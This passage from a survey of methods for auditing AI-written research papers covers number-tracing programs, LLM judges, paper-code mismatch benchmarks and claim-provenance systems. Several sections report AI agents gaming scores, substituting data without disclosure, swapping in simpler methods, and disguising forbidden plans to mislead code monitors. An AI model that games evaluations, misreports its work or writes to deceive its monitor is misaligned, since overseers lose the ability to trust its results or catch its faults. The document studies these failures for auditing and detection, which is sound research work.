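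The program *certifies* a number if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1, which in practice means it has to beat all ten decoys. It calls a number *untraced* if no entry outside the bulk data matches. It calls the rest *unattributed*, meaning the value is in the files but the program can't identify its source. The team set both thresholds before labeling any numbers, so it could not have tuned them to fit the labels.

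One paper in the sample reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and a result file contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The difference is 0.00003, within the tolerance of 0.00005, and the label shared enough words with the paper's sentence to score 0.38. The decoys ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, and none scored as high. The program certified the number, and the annotator labeled it traceable.

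Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that worked on raw sensor data. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, so an ordinary search would have accepted it. The best match, a setting in a training configuration, scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the program left the number unattributed. The annotator labeled it wrong source. One more shared word would probably have raised the score above the threshold.

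The program can also certify a misattributed number. In the invented example of the review classifier, the manuscript gives 84.0% as an average over three seeds, although it is the accuracy of the second seed alone. Suppose a result file lists 0.840 under "rare_words/seed_2/test_accuracy". The value matches, "rare", "words" and "accuracy" occur in both places, and the score is about 0.3. If no neighboring value occurs in the files, the program certifies the number, because it compares words but does not check whether the value is an average or the result of a single seed.

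### How often the program is right

Of the 85 labeled numbers the program certified, 78 were traceable (92%, 95% interval 84% to 97%). In the submissions the team had set aside until the program was finished, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable. Correcting the generous labels from the first round might lower the 92% somewhat.

The program achieves this accuracy by certifying few numbers. It finds only about a third of the traceable ones and settles about a quarter of a paper's results. Of the 126 labeled results that it did not certify, 80 were traceable. A reader who treated a missing certificate as a sign of error would therefore be wrong more often than right.

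The team looked at 37 traceable numbers that the program had missed. For 18 of them, an unrelated log line or a vaguely labeled entry had scored higher than the true source. For another 13, the program had the right source, but its score fell just short of the threshold, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and many of its words had nothing to do with the one being traced. The other six came from dense grids of similar results, where decoys scored as well as the real value.

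Almost all the accuracy comes from comparing words. With the context score alone, the program would have accepted 103 numbers, of which 95 (92%) were traceable. Adding the decoys leaves that percentage unchanged and loses 17 correct answers. The decoys do help against made-up values, reducing the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the program certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%. For someone worried only about mix-ups, the version without decoys would be better.

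The team also tried two other methods. One searches for the value anywhere in the files. The other gives Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the passage, the labeling guide and the three best-matching entries, and asks it for a label. The table covers the 129 labeled results that the team had not used to adjust any method. Of these, 94 were traceable and 35 were not.

| Method | Accepted | Traceable among them | Unsupported numbers accepted |
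|---|---|---|---|
| Value anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 (74%) | 33 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 11 of 35 |
| The team's program | 57 | 51 (89%) | 6 of 35 |
| Both program and Claude | 52 | 51 (98%) | 1 of 35 |

Searching for the value is nearly useless. Depending on the sample, and after weighting, it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

The language model found almost every traceable number. But across all the labels, it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers, while the program accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers of either kind. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat accepting misattributed numbers as the model's main weakness. However, the model accepted far more numbers overall, and in the table the two methods were right about the same share of the numbers they accepted. The program's clearer advantages are that it costs nothing to rerun and that anyone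 can look up the entry behind each verdict. The model also depended on the program to pick its three entries.

Accepting a number only when both methods agree looks very reliable, with one error in 52. However, the exact confidence interval for the share of correct results extends down to 90%, and this rule leaves almost half of the traceable numbers unsettled.

Sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, did worse than the shared-word count. When the team tuned them for the same accuracy, they accepted only 21 of the 129 results. In result files, a single word distinguishes "mean" from "std" (standard deviation), and a measure of general similarity easily misses that difference.

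### Ninety-nine submissions

The team then ran its program on the whole benchmark and obtained results for 99 submissions with 14,577 numbers. Three other submissions contained no suitable numbers, and the remaining 33 were too large, took too long or failed. The averages below are per submission.

| Agent | Submissions | Numbers per submission | Certified | Judge's failure rate for number traceability |
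|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 28 | 76% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 104 | 63% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 130 | 17% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 159 | 17% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 151 | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 236 | 12% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 140 | 9% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 104 | 8% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 179 | 8% | 56% |

OpenAI's two agents are far ahead of the others. The team attributes the gap to how traceable each agent's numbers are, and argues that the program works equally well on all the agents' papers. In the labeled sample, the program certified 50% of the traceable numbers from GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% of those from all other agents.

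That argument doesn't hold, because the similarity comes from how the team drew its sample. For each submission, the team chose about 40% of the sampled numbers from those the program had certified, so the share was bound to be similar for every agent. The table suggests that the program works much better on some papers than on others. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers. If 92% of those certified numbers are traceable, as in the labeled sample, the program must have certified at least 70% of that agent's traceable numbers, about twice its average rate. Astra's four papers contain few numbers, and its files may have clearer labels.

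So OpenAI's agents probably leave records that are easier to follow, which is useful in itself. But the gap between 76% and 8% doesn't measure a difference in the share of correct numbers, and it rests on only four of GPT-6 Astra's fifteen submissions.

The judge found few faults in Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, yet the program certified only 14% of them. The judge applies only two or three criteria for traceability to each submission, so it mostly checks headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that this agent reports its headline results correctly but is less careful with the rest. When they read 14 of its uncertified numbers, they found some that were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and others that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

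Any search of result files will miss numbers that were calculated from other numbers. *NumTrace* (2026), an audit method for AI agents that write financial reports, addresses this by recording whether an agent copied or calculated each number. For a calculated number, it also records the formula and the exact source of each input.

### A second judge

All the failure rates at the start of this section come from one judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents evaluated. It gave its own submissions the best marks and found no mismatch between paper and code in any of them. To see how much the choice of judge matters, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria.

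The new judge, Claude Opus 5.5, passed twelve of the thirty submissions on integrity, and the official judge passed six. They disagreed about eight submissions, seven of which only the new judge passed. If both judges were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the new judge was more lenient on individual criteria, where it failed submissions at a rate 5.4 percentage points lower on average (p = 0.014).

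| Developer of the agent | Submissions | Criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, ranked the three groups in the same order, so OpenAI's lead is unlikely to come only from favoritism by OpenAI's model. Compared with the official judge, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward agents from Anthropic, its own developer. That might be favoritism, but there were so few submissions that chance could also produce the differences between the groups. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to the files, which could explain part of the gap between them.

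The doubling from six to twelve is less certain than it sounds, because Claude Opus 5.5 graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once and its pass-or-fail verdicts are not very stable. *Into the Unknown* had both models grade the same 52 submissions four times each. All four integrity verdicts agreed for 86.5% of submissions with GPT-6 Astra as judge, but for only 69.2% with Claude Opus 5.5. On individual criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent, with 92.7% agreement against 87.6% for GPT-6 Astra. A submission passes only if it meets every criterion, so one changed answer can reverse the verdict, and Claude's changes seem to have affected the deciding criteria more often than GPT-6 Astra's did.

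Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the judges disagreed because they applied different standards, not because of noise, since each judge was highly consistent with itself. Their evidence of this consistency for Claude Opus 5.5 is the four submissions it graded more than once. The larger test suggests that another run might have changed some of the twelve passes to failures and some of the failures to passes.

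Nobody has established which judge is more accurate, and the team did not review the 438 verdicts on which the two disagreed. For *Into the Unknown*, scientists read some of the papers, and the official grading matched theirs on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its research goal. But the scientists were not asked to check the numbers against the logs.

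## How auditors detect mismatches, and what each method misses

Auditors can compare a paper with the evidence behind it in five ways, and most of the audits described so far combined two or more.

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper alone | The manuscript | Contradictions in the text, impossible values | Any error the paper repeats consistently |
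| Static analysis | Code and stored files | Hard-coded values, methods the code never implements | Faults that appear only when the program runs |
| Matching numbers to logs | Result files and logs | Miscopied numbers, numbers without a source | False values already in the log, claims made in words |
| Re-execution | Complete code, data and hardware | Scores the code cannot produce | Hard-coded values, wrong descriptions of the method |
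| Human or LLM judgement over all files | Everything above, ideally with transcripts | Potentially any of these errors | Varies with the judge, the instructions and the amount of material |

In the invented review classifier example, the errors an auditor catches depend on the method. If the coding model typed 87.0 into the program, a rerun will print 87.0 again and a search of the logs will find it, so both checks will seem to confirm the paper. If the writing model instead copied 84.0% from the second seed, a search will still find a match, but a rerun will give an average near 82.5% and reveal the error.

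With static analysis, auditors have trouble determining why code or data is missing. In its audit of a study on whether made-up papers can fool AI reviewers, Agents4Science noted that the paper described a calibration on ICLR 2025 submissions, but that the code contained neither the data nor the logic for it. Reading the code can't show whether the calibration was skipped or its files were left out of the upload.

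### Substituted data behind plausible scores

Luo and colleagues had the complete files from two systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2, and found that both sometimes replaced the data they were supposed to use. The team had invented a task that no language model could have seen in training. The systems had to build a classifier that labeled sequences of colored shapes "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule, such as exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

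To catch systems that trained on the test data, the team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious.

Neither system trained on the test data. But in two of twenty Agent Laboratory runs and five of twenty AI Scientist-v2 runs, the system used only part of the supplied data or generated its own. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed this, and the AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes didn't either. (The team's text gives four runs per setting, but its tables list five, which is a small mismatch of its own.)

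Four of the five AI Scientist-v2 runs scored between 97% and 100%. A reader who didn't know about the flipped labels might have thought this was a breakthrough, because the task description gave the best previous result as 80% or 70%. One of the Agent Laboratory runs was harder to catch because it reported 66% on synthetic data, which is below the 70% ceiling and looks ordinary. According to the logs, the system generated the data to speed up training or prototyping.

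A separate trial provided the evidence that both systems favor experiments with good test scores. Researchers normally choose between versions of a model by their scores on validation data and keep the test data for a final measurement. The team took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst validation score had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never picked that experiment before the change, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A result selected this way can match its own log and code exactly, so an auditor needs the records of the rejected experiments to notice the selection.

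### A detection test with planted faults

The same team ran the detection test mentioned in the first section. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects by the two systems, half with the fault and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each project had the fault, and its accuracy rose from 51% with the paper alone to 74% with the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, all files | Faults found, all files | False alarms, all files |
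|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Only favorable runs reported | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

Natural cases of leakage and metric misuse were too rare, so the team planted them, which limits what these figures mean. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If they left the papers unchanged, the papers contained no trace of the fault, and a judge who saw only the paper could only guess. The extra files improved accuracy by about 35 and 25 points for the two planted faults but by only 15 to 17 points for the other two, and the smaller gain is probably a better guide to real cases.

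Gemini's task was also easier than most auditors', because its prompt specified the fault and included rules for detecting it. Even with all the files, it raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. Half the projects in the test had the fault. If only one in ten had it, fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

### Looking for known differences between papers and code

Auditors can achieve high precision. Experts confirmed 98.6% of the mismatches that FabScore detected with Claude Code, and 92% of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program certified were traceable. Neither figure measures how many mismatches an auditor overlooks. To measure that, researchers need papers with known mismatches.

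*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects such cases from published research. The researchers searched 10,636 problem reports that users had posted on code repositories and 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. Language models picked out candidates, the researchers filtered them by hand, and two models checked the rest against the papers and code. This left 92 real discrepancies in 72 papers. In one, the paper describes scaling and shifting a layer's output by two learned quantities, but the code first squeezes both into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers also used GPT-5 to plant 543 discrepancies in code from computer science, physics and other fields.

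Of the 22 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best, but each found only 46.7% of the real discrepancies. With 92 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 57%. The models struggled most with components the paper doesn't mention, with long inputs, and with papers that were not in their training data. The last weakness matters for auditing AI research because a newly generated paper is never in the auditor's training data.

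The benchmark, SciCoQA, leaves out some of the faults that concern auditors of AI-written papers. It excludes bugs, routine implementation details, and default settings that differ from the paper's but that a user can change to match. FabScore, by contrast, counts a claim as mismatched if a bug invalidates the run behind it. SciCoQA also doesn't test whether reported numbers match the logs. Its 46.7% figure might understate how often the crudest faults in AI-written papers are caught, because a program that draws its results at random is probably easier to spot than a slightly altered formula.

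A model that starts with the paper and looks for each claim in the code is unlikely to find a component the paper never mentions. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore had several agents search in both directions. Some looked for the paper's claims in the code, while others looked for notable parts of the code in the paper. The second search could be useful for AI-written papers, where the code may contain an undisclosed shortcut, such as the function in *Beyond Execution* that looks up answers.

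Searching both ways produces more false alarms. On the real SciCoQA cases, a single agent running on GPT-5.4 had a recall of 58.7% and a precision of 91.5%. A simple team of agents raised recall to 75.0%, but precision fell to 74.2%. The team found 15 more discrepancies than the single agent but also reported 19 more false alarms. Some agents read too much into a general description and then reported a mismatch when the code did something else. Others reported trivial code that no paper would describe.

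Dude is designed to prevent both errors. A "negotiator" agent goes back to the paper to clarify vague claims, and separate filters remove code that has little to do with the paper's contribution. A number-compression routine, for example, would matter in a paper about shrinking models but not in one about a new classifier. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that Dude outperforms other methods by up to 22.8% in recall and 9.0% in precision, apparently in percentage points.

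The team's precision figures depend partly on how generously they judged discrepancies that weren't in SciCoQA's list, which Dude often reports. They left these out of the calculation if they seemed valid, and counted one as a false alarm only if they and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged it wrong or trivial. The single agent's 58.7% also can't be compared directly with the earlier 46.7%, because the two studies used different models to decide whether a discrepancy had been found.

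BioCon, a bioinformatics benchmark, sets an easier task. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, built it from 48 software projects by pairing sentences from papers with functions from code. A pair counts as consistent only if three experts agree that the function does what the sentence describes. To create inconsistent pairs, the team matched the sentence with a different function, either a similar one from the same project or a random one from another project. A model can often reject such a pair by noticing that the function does a different job. An auditor usually has the right function and needs to find the one step in it that departs from the paper. Success on BioCon wouldn't show that a model can find that step.

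### Tracing numbers or asking a model

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) compared a number-tracing program with a language model on the same kind of report. The system under test, CrossAudit, requires every number in a report to come with a file name and a quotation from that file. A program then checks the quotation against the file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program had a harder task because it had to find the source itself.

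The checks flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log, but none of 25 reports in which the false value was also in both files. Both results follow largely from how the checks work, since a program that compares files can't detect an error they all share. The language model flagged 23 of those 25 reports, although only 21 of its objections identified the actual fault. The experiment shows that the two methods complement each other well, at least on faults constructed for a test.

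The model was useful but raised many false alarms on scientific code. Dong used SciCode, a set of research problems divided into steps, with numerical tests written by scientists. Dong gave the model each step's description and program, but not the tests, and had it read each program eight times. A serious objection in any of the eight readings counted as a flag.

| How the prompt presented the task | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
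|---|---|---|
| As the whole research problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| As the single step the program should perform | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The programs were the same in both rows. With the first prompt, the model sometimes flagged a correct step for not solving the whole problem. An auditor of AI-written papers could easily make the same mistake by comparing one file with the paper's entire method section. With the second prompt and only one reading, the model flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the correct ones.

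When the model that had written the programs audited them, its recall was 46.9 points lower than the outside model's with either prompt, though it also raised fewer false alarms. This is relevant to audits such as the Google team's, where Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote and judged the papers. But the two auditors in Dong's study were different models, so the gap may reflect a difference in ability rather than one model's leniency toward its own work.

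The false-alarm rates are uncertain. In the studies of reports and data, some of the model's objections to supposedly clean items were right, because the items had unintended defects. SciCode has a similar problem, since other researchers found that some of its tests reject correct solutions. Dong's study would also benefit from independent replication, because it is a single-author preprint and an AI agent ran the research.

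### Human papers have mismatches too

All 92 real paper-code mismatches in SciCoQA come from ordinary published research, so such mismatches are not unique to AI. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), which argues for making machine-learning results easier to verify, also calls such differences "not uncommon" but gives no rate.

The available rates measure reproducibility rather than mismatches. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study in which Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their official code. He succeeded with 63.5%, where success meant that at least 75% of a paper's claims held up. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped, so many of the failures may have come from missing detail in the papers rather than false descriptions. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of software-engineering papers in which only 13.3% were free of reproducibility problems, a much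 broader category than mismatches.

The sources of SciCoQA don't show how common discrepancies are either. The 171 reproduction reports yielded 65 discrepancies that passed the manual check, but these counts don't give the share of papers with a discrepancy. A single report can describe several, and people trying to reproduce a result don't necessarily compare every part of the paper with the code.

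None of the audits in the earlier sections included a comparison group of human-written papers. FabScore would be a good candidate for this comparison because it needs only a paper and its repository.

The mismatches may still differ in kind. About half of the real cases in SciCoQA concern the algorithm or the loss function, the quantity that a model minimizes during training. In FabScore, the largest group is simulated or hard-coded values. Part of this difference could come from how the two teams collected and defined their cases. In bioinformatics, Xu and colleagues found that inconsistencies most often came from details the developers considered unimportant, which is a different problem from made-up results.

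### Blind spots the methods share

Missing files limit every method that checks more than the paper itself. Human researchers often release only a trained model and the code for using it, which makes it nearly impossible to know what data the model was trained on. Published code may also lack steps that raised the reported score, such as combining the predictions of several models. The problem may be growing, since Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences.

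The main limit on re-execution is the length of experiments, since a reviewer can't repeat weeks of training on a large cluster. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a check that needs less computing, in which authors submit their model's predictions and reviewers rerun only the program that calculates the score. Five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. This check would catch copying errors and faulty score calculations, but it would not show that the predictions came from the model in the paper, because authors could forge the prediction files.

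Random variation makes small differences hard to interpret. If one run of the invented classifier reaches 81.0% and another 84.0%, a new result of 82% neither confirms nor refutes either figure. Auditors who set a wide tolerance will miss some wrong numbers, but narrowing it will make them reject honestly reported results.

Language-model auditors also vary from one reading to the next. Dong's test on general-purpose code used only programs that had already passed their visible tests. The model found an average of 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading. Over eight readings combined, it found 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. An audit that reports a single reading may therefore miss faults the same model would have found on another.

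The hardest case is code that faithfully carries out a bad experiment, such as training on the test data. Rerunning the code only confirms the score, and Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that checking logs cannot fully prevent such experiments. Checking logs also cannot rule out "lookup cheating", where a program uses the test examples' identifiers to retrieve the right answers.

Someone therefore has to judge the experiment itself, and language models have been unreliable at this. The blog Fetch Decode Execute describes how its author and colleagues tested four models on 20 common mistakes in machine-learning code. The best model, GitHub Copilot, found half. The models generally recognized elementary errors, such as using plain accuracy when one category is far more common than the others. These were older models, and newer ones may well do better.

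## Systems built to tie each claim to a run

An auditor who has only the finished files must work out where each number came from. Several systems from 2026 record that source with each sentence they write. They differ mainly in when they check the link between the two. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such record-keeping, distinguishes checks before an agent acts, while it works, after it has finished, and throughout. ScientistOne, the Google system that did best in its developers' comparison with four others, checks claims while it writes. A project at Anthropic checks them before an experiment can receive a score.

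### Tags in ScientistOne's drafts

ScientistOne writes an outline before the paper. To make it, a language model reads the experiment log, the scores, the program and a summary of the literature, then writes out the argument and tags every factual claim. Each tag points to one item in the system's files, such as a line of the log, an entry in the score file, an ablation result or a cited paper.

In Meng and colleagues' system, an ordinary program then checks that the outline's reported score matches the score of the best run, that every tagged file exists, and that each baseline figure either traces back to the literature summary or is labeled "estimated". A language model then looks for faults the program can't detect, such as contradictions, exaggeration and unfair baselines, and another call to a language model rewrites the outline. This cycle runs at most twice. If too few claims have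 support at the end, the system abandons the paper, an option MLR-Agent lacked.

Only then does ScientistOne write the paper, section by section. Paraphrasing can introduce new errors, so the sentences carry tags again, and a component called the Claim Verifier compares them with their sources:

- A number must match a number at the tagged place. In the log, a match up to three lines away also counts.
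- For a citation, a language model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence.
- A statement about the method must share enough wording with the tagged part of the experiment log.

The system drops claims without a source, and a language model rewrites or removes the sentences that failed. It also strips the tags from the finished paper.

### What a pass means

The verifier found 639 numerical claims in fifteen papers and passed 627 of them (98.1%). Most of the twelve failures were errors by the verifier. For example, it treated the "80GB" in a hardware description as a result and parsed the subscript *k* − 1 as the number −1.0. The team inspected the twelve by hand and found at most two to four real mismatches, so they put the corrected pass rate at about 99%.

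The team reports no similar check of the 627 passes, and a pass is fairly easy to get. The two numbers may differ by up to 5%. In the invented review classifier example, the reported 84.0% is less than 2% above the true average of 82.5%, so the wrong average would pass. It would pass even without the tolerance if its tag pointed to the second seed's line in the log, since the verifier, like Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program, doesn't check whether a value is an average.

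The tags make coincidental matches less likely because the verifier looks at only a few lines, whereas a search of a whole folder finds a match for almost any number. The team confirmed the main scores in a separate audit by rerunning the programs, so those scores are more certain than the 639 claims as a group.

Statements about method are less well protected. One ScientistOne paper, on cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers, described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the submitted program was a fixed routing procedure that never calls a language model. Meng and colleagues say the verifier catches nearly all such errors by comparing the method with the code, but they also describe this check as comparing the method with the experiment log. That may be why it missed this error, since ScientistOne uses a language model to develop its programs and the log could easily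 contain similar wording.

These systems can also fail to check claims without numbers. An automated reviewer gave ScientistOne's three load-balancing papers scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute such differences to exaggerated wording, such as "near-optimal", in the rejected papers. The accepted papers made more careful claims from the same data.

The team concludes that recording evidence while writing makes papers more verifiable than reconstructing it afterwards. The results fit that conclusion, but the team reports no run with the tags or the verifier switched off. Unlike AutoResearchClaw's writing model, ScientistOne's also receives the program's code, and this alone might explain much of the improvement. AI-Researcher did almost as well on this check without any tags.

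The references are somewhat clearer evidence that design matters. DeepScientist had instructions to look up references in academic databases but could ignore them. It never did a lookup in fifteen runs, and 42 of its 201 references did not exist. ScientistOne and The AI Scientist-v2 do not leave that choice to the agent. ScientistOne takes every reference from a database, and all 337 were real. The AI Scientist-v2 also retrieves its references, and all 159 were real.

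### No score until the description matches

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that try to train language models out of faults such as agreeing with whatever a user believes. Each agent proposes a training method, trains a small model for about half an hour, and receives a score from a separate evaluator. Together they produced 1,601 methods.

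Before training, the agent must write a short paper about its method, including the training objective, data and settings. The paper contains no results. One monitor reads the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the code does anything materially different or if the paper leaves out a detail needed to repeat the run.

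Approval applies only to that exact version of the code, so the method needs approval again if the agent edits it. The evaluator does not score unapproved methods. The system freezes the paper before anyone sees a result and later posts it unchanged with the score. This resembles preregistration in medicine, where researchers publish their plan before they collect data.

Under this rule, an agent can't swap in a simpler method under the old name, as Trehan and Chopra's coding agent did, unless the monitor misses the change. It also can't adjust the description to suit the score. But the short paper contains no results, so the rule doesn't prevent someone from miscopying a score into a later report.

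The main text does not report how often the monitor rejected a paper or wrongly approved one, so it is hard to tell how much the rule achieved. The published figures come from a separate search for cheating after the runs. A monitor scanned the record of every method, including the agent's reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases in full, confirming cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%).

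In eight of the 39, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. One agent wrote of such a plan, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". These transcripts are much better evidence of intent than a wrong number in a paper. They also suggest that a drawback of approval rules is that they give an agent a reason to write for the monitor instead of the reader.

The 39 are a minimum, because they include only what the monitors noticed. Claude Opus 4.8 was also reviewing the work of agents that ran on the same model, and in Dong's study the model that wrote the programs found far fewer of their defects than an outside model did. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation.

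### Records from the literature to the conclusion

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCIENTIST, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that records three links for its claims. The cited literature must support the idea, the program that ran must implement the design credited with the result, and the experiments must support the conclusion as worded.

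To maintain these links, XCIENTIST stores passages from the literature together with the methods, datasets and conditions they describe. It divides each idea into components, each with a source and a proposed test. It then turns the chosen idea into "validation contracts", which list the inputs, permitted operations, required files and acceptance checks for each stage. Separate validators inspect the output before the next stage begins, and failed checks stay in the record.

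Wang and colleagues use "claim drift" to describe cases where a system still presents a claim as supported although one of the claim's links is broken. In one run, for example, the AI Scientist-v2 proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it. A documented change of plan does not count as drift if the system updates its claims to match.

The team audited four systems on three tasks: memory for language-model agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks for physics problems. For each link, they sorted the claims into supported, drifted (*D*) and unverifiable (*U*). With *N* as the number of claims that need the link,

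claim drift rate = (*D* + *U*) / *N*

XCIENTIST's rates ran from 3.6% to 16.7% and were the lowest in all nine comparisons. The other systems' rates ran from 10% to 100%.

The name is misleading because the formula counts a missing record as drift. XCIENTIST's highest rate, 16.7%, comes from six unverifiable claims out of 36, with no confirmed mismatch. Its lowest, 3.6%, comes from one confirmed mismatch in 28 claims. The table below totals the team's counts for each system. A claim that needs several links counts once for each link.

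| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches among settled checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 (7%) | 0.9% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 (50%) | 1.8% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 (59%) | 13.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 (42%) | 9.9% |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that XCIENTIST's advantage is mostly that fewer of its claims are unverifiable. Its confirmed mismatches are about as rare as EvoScientist's. The other two systems did worse, but they were assessed on only six and seven cases.

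The audit also favors XCIENTIST in two ways. First, like the Google audit, it tests what the developers designed their own system to do. Second, it covers the claims each system itself accepted, so a system could lower its rate by recording many small claims that are easy to verify. XCIENTIST had about three times as many accepted claims as any other system.

Good records did not show which parts of a design caused a gain. XCIENTIST's memory system raised a standard measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% fewer tokens (the units of text a language model processes). But some components were never removed to test their effect, so the team credits the gain only to the system as a whole. On the traffic task, removal tests gave little support for one component, and XCIENTIST replaced it.

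### A shared format for the record

ScientistOne, XCIENTIST and the Anthropic agents each keep records in a different format, so an outside auditor would have to learn each one. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format. Each claim gets its own identifier, as do programs and results tables. The log links the claim to its evidence, the value the system read there, and the outcome of every check. Systems can add entries to the log but cannot overwrite them.

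In their example, a draft reports 87.4 when the seventh run's results contain 84.7. The log would contain the claim, the table behind it, both values, the version of the checking program and its verdict. If a later draft corrected the number, the failed check would stay in the log. An auditor could list every unsupported claim with a single query instead of reading thousands of entries.

Two of the proposed rules address problems that auditors already have. One requires the log to keep rejected candidates and failed runs, which an auditor needs to see that a system chose its experiments by their test scores. The other requires an entry for each withheld file, so auditors could tell private evidence from missing evidence, which FabScore often couldn't do.

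Yin and colleagues give an argument and examples but no evaluation. They suggest measuring how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims in machine-written papers with and without such a log. They acknowledge that the log would not prevent fabrication, because a hard-coded value would appear in it as the program's output. They consider the hardest open question to be how much detail to record, since a log of every scratch file would be as hard to use as the folders auditors search now.

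### Good records of bad experiments

A claim can have a complete and accurate record and still rest on an unsound experiment. For example, the ScientistOne program that moved values between columns on the database task got a real score, so a tag pointing to that score would be valid.

More searching made this worse. ScientistOne normally evaluates up to four versions of a program at each node of its search. With that limit, the team's checker flagged almost none of the solutions to the database task for gaming the score. With a limit of eight, it flagged about half, and with twenty, about 70%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the increase is large.

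The experimental rules can also inflate a score, even if the paper copies it perfectly. Meng and colleagues tested ScientistOne on five past contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The benchmark officially allows a single submission, but they let the system request up to sixteen scores on the test data and use them to select its best models, partly so that its papers could report accurate test results. Such selection usually inflates the score a little.

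Anthropic's agents found a similar loophole. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The short paper matched the code each time, so the monitor that compared them had no mismatch to flag. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

A new measurement protects against lucky results more than a better record does. The Anthropic team hid one benchmark per fault from the agents and scored the leading methods on it afterwards. For all ten faults, the top method still did better than the untrained model.

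## Invention, pipeline fault or careless reporting: what the evidence says about causes

Most of the audited papers came from systems that kept no record linking each claim to a run. For those papers, auditors have to infer the cause of a mismatch from whatever the run left behind.

### What each cause would leave behind

If a model invented a number, it should not be possible to find that number among the saved values or calculate it from them. Failing to find a source is only weak evidence of invention, since files may be missing. Code or logs that record the invention itself are much stronger evidence. For example, a line of code may add random variation to a preset success rate, or a log may record that an experiment crashed and the agent then wrote a script to simulate its results.

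A pipeline fault should produce the same error in run after run, and the error should disappear when someone repairs the connection between stages and changes nothing else. Repetition alone is weak evidence of a pipeline fault, because language models can make the same error repeatedly without one. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026), five agents worked separately on the same physics problem, each in a simple loop of writing and running code. Three misread their results in the same way, although they had no chain of stages that could have mixed up their material.

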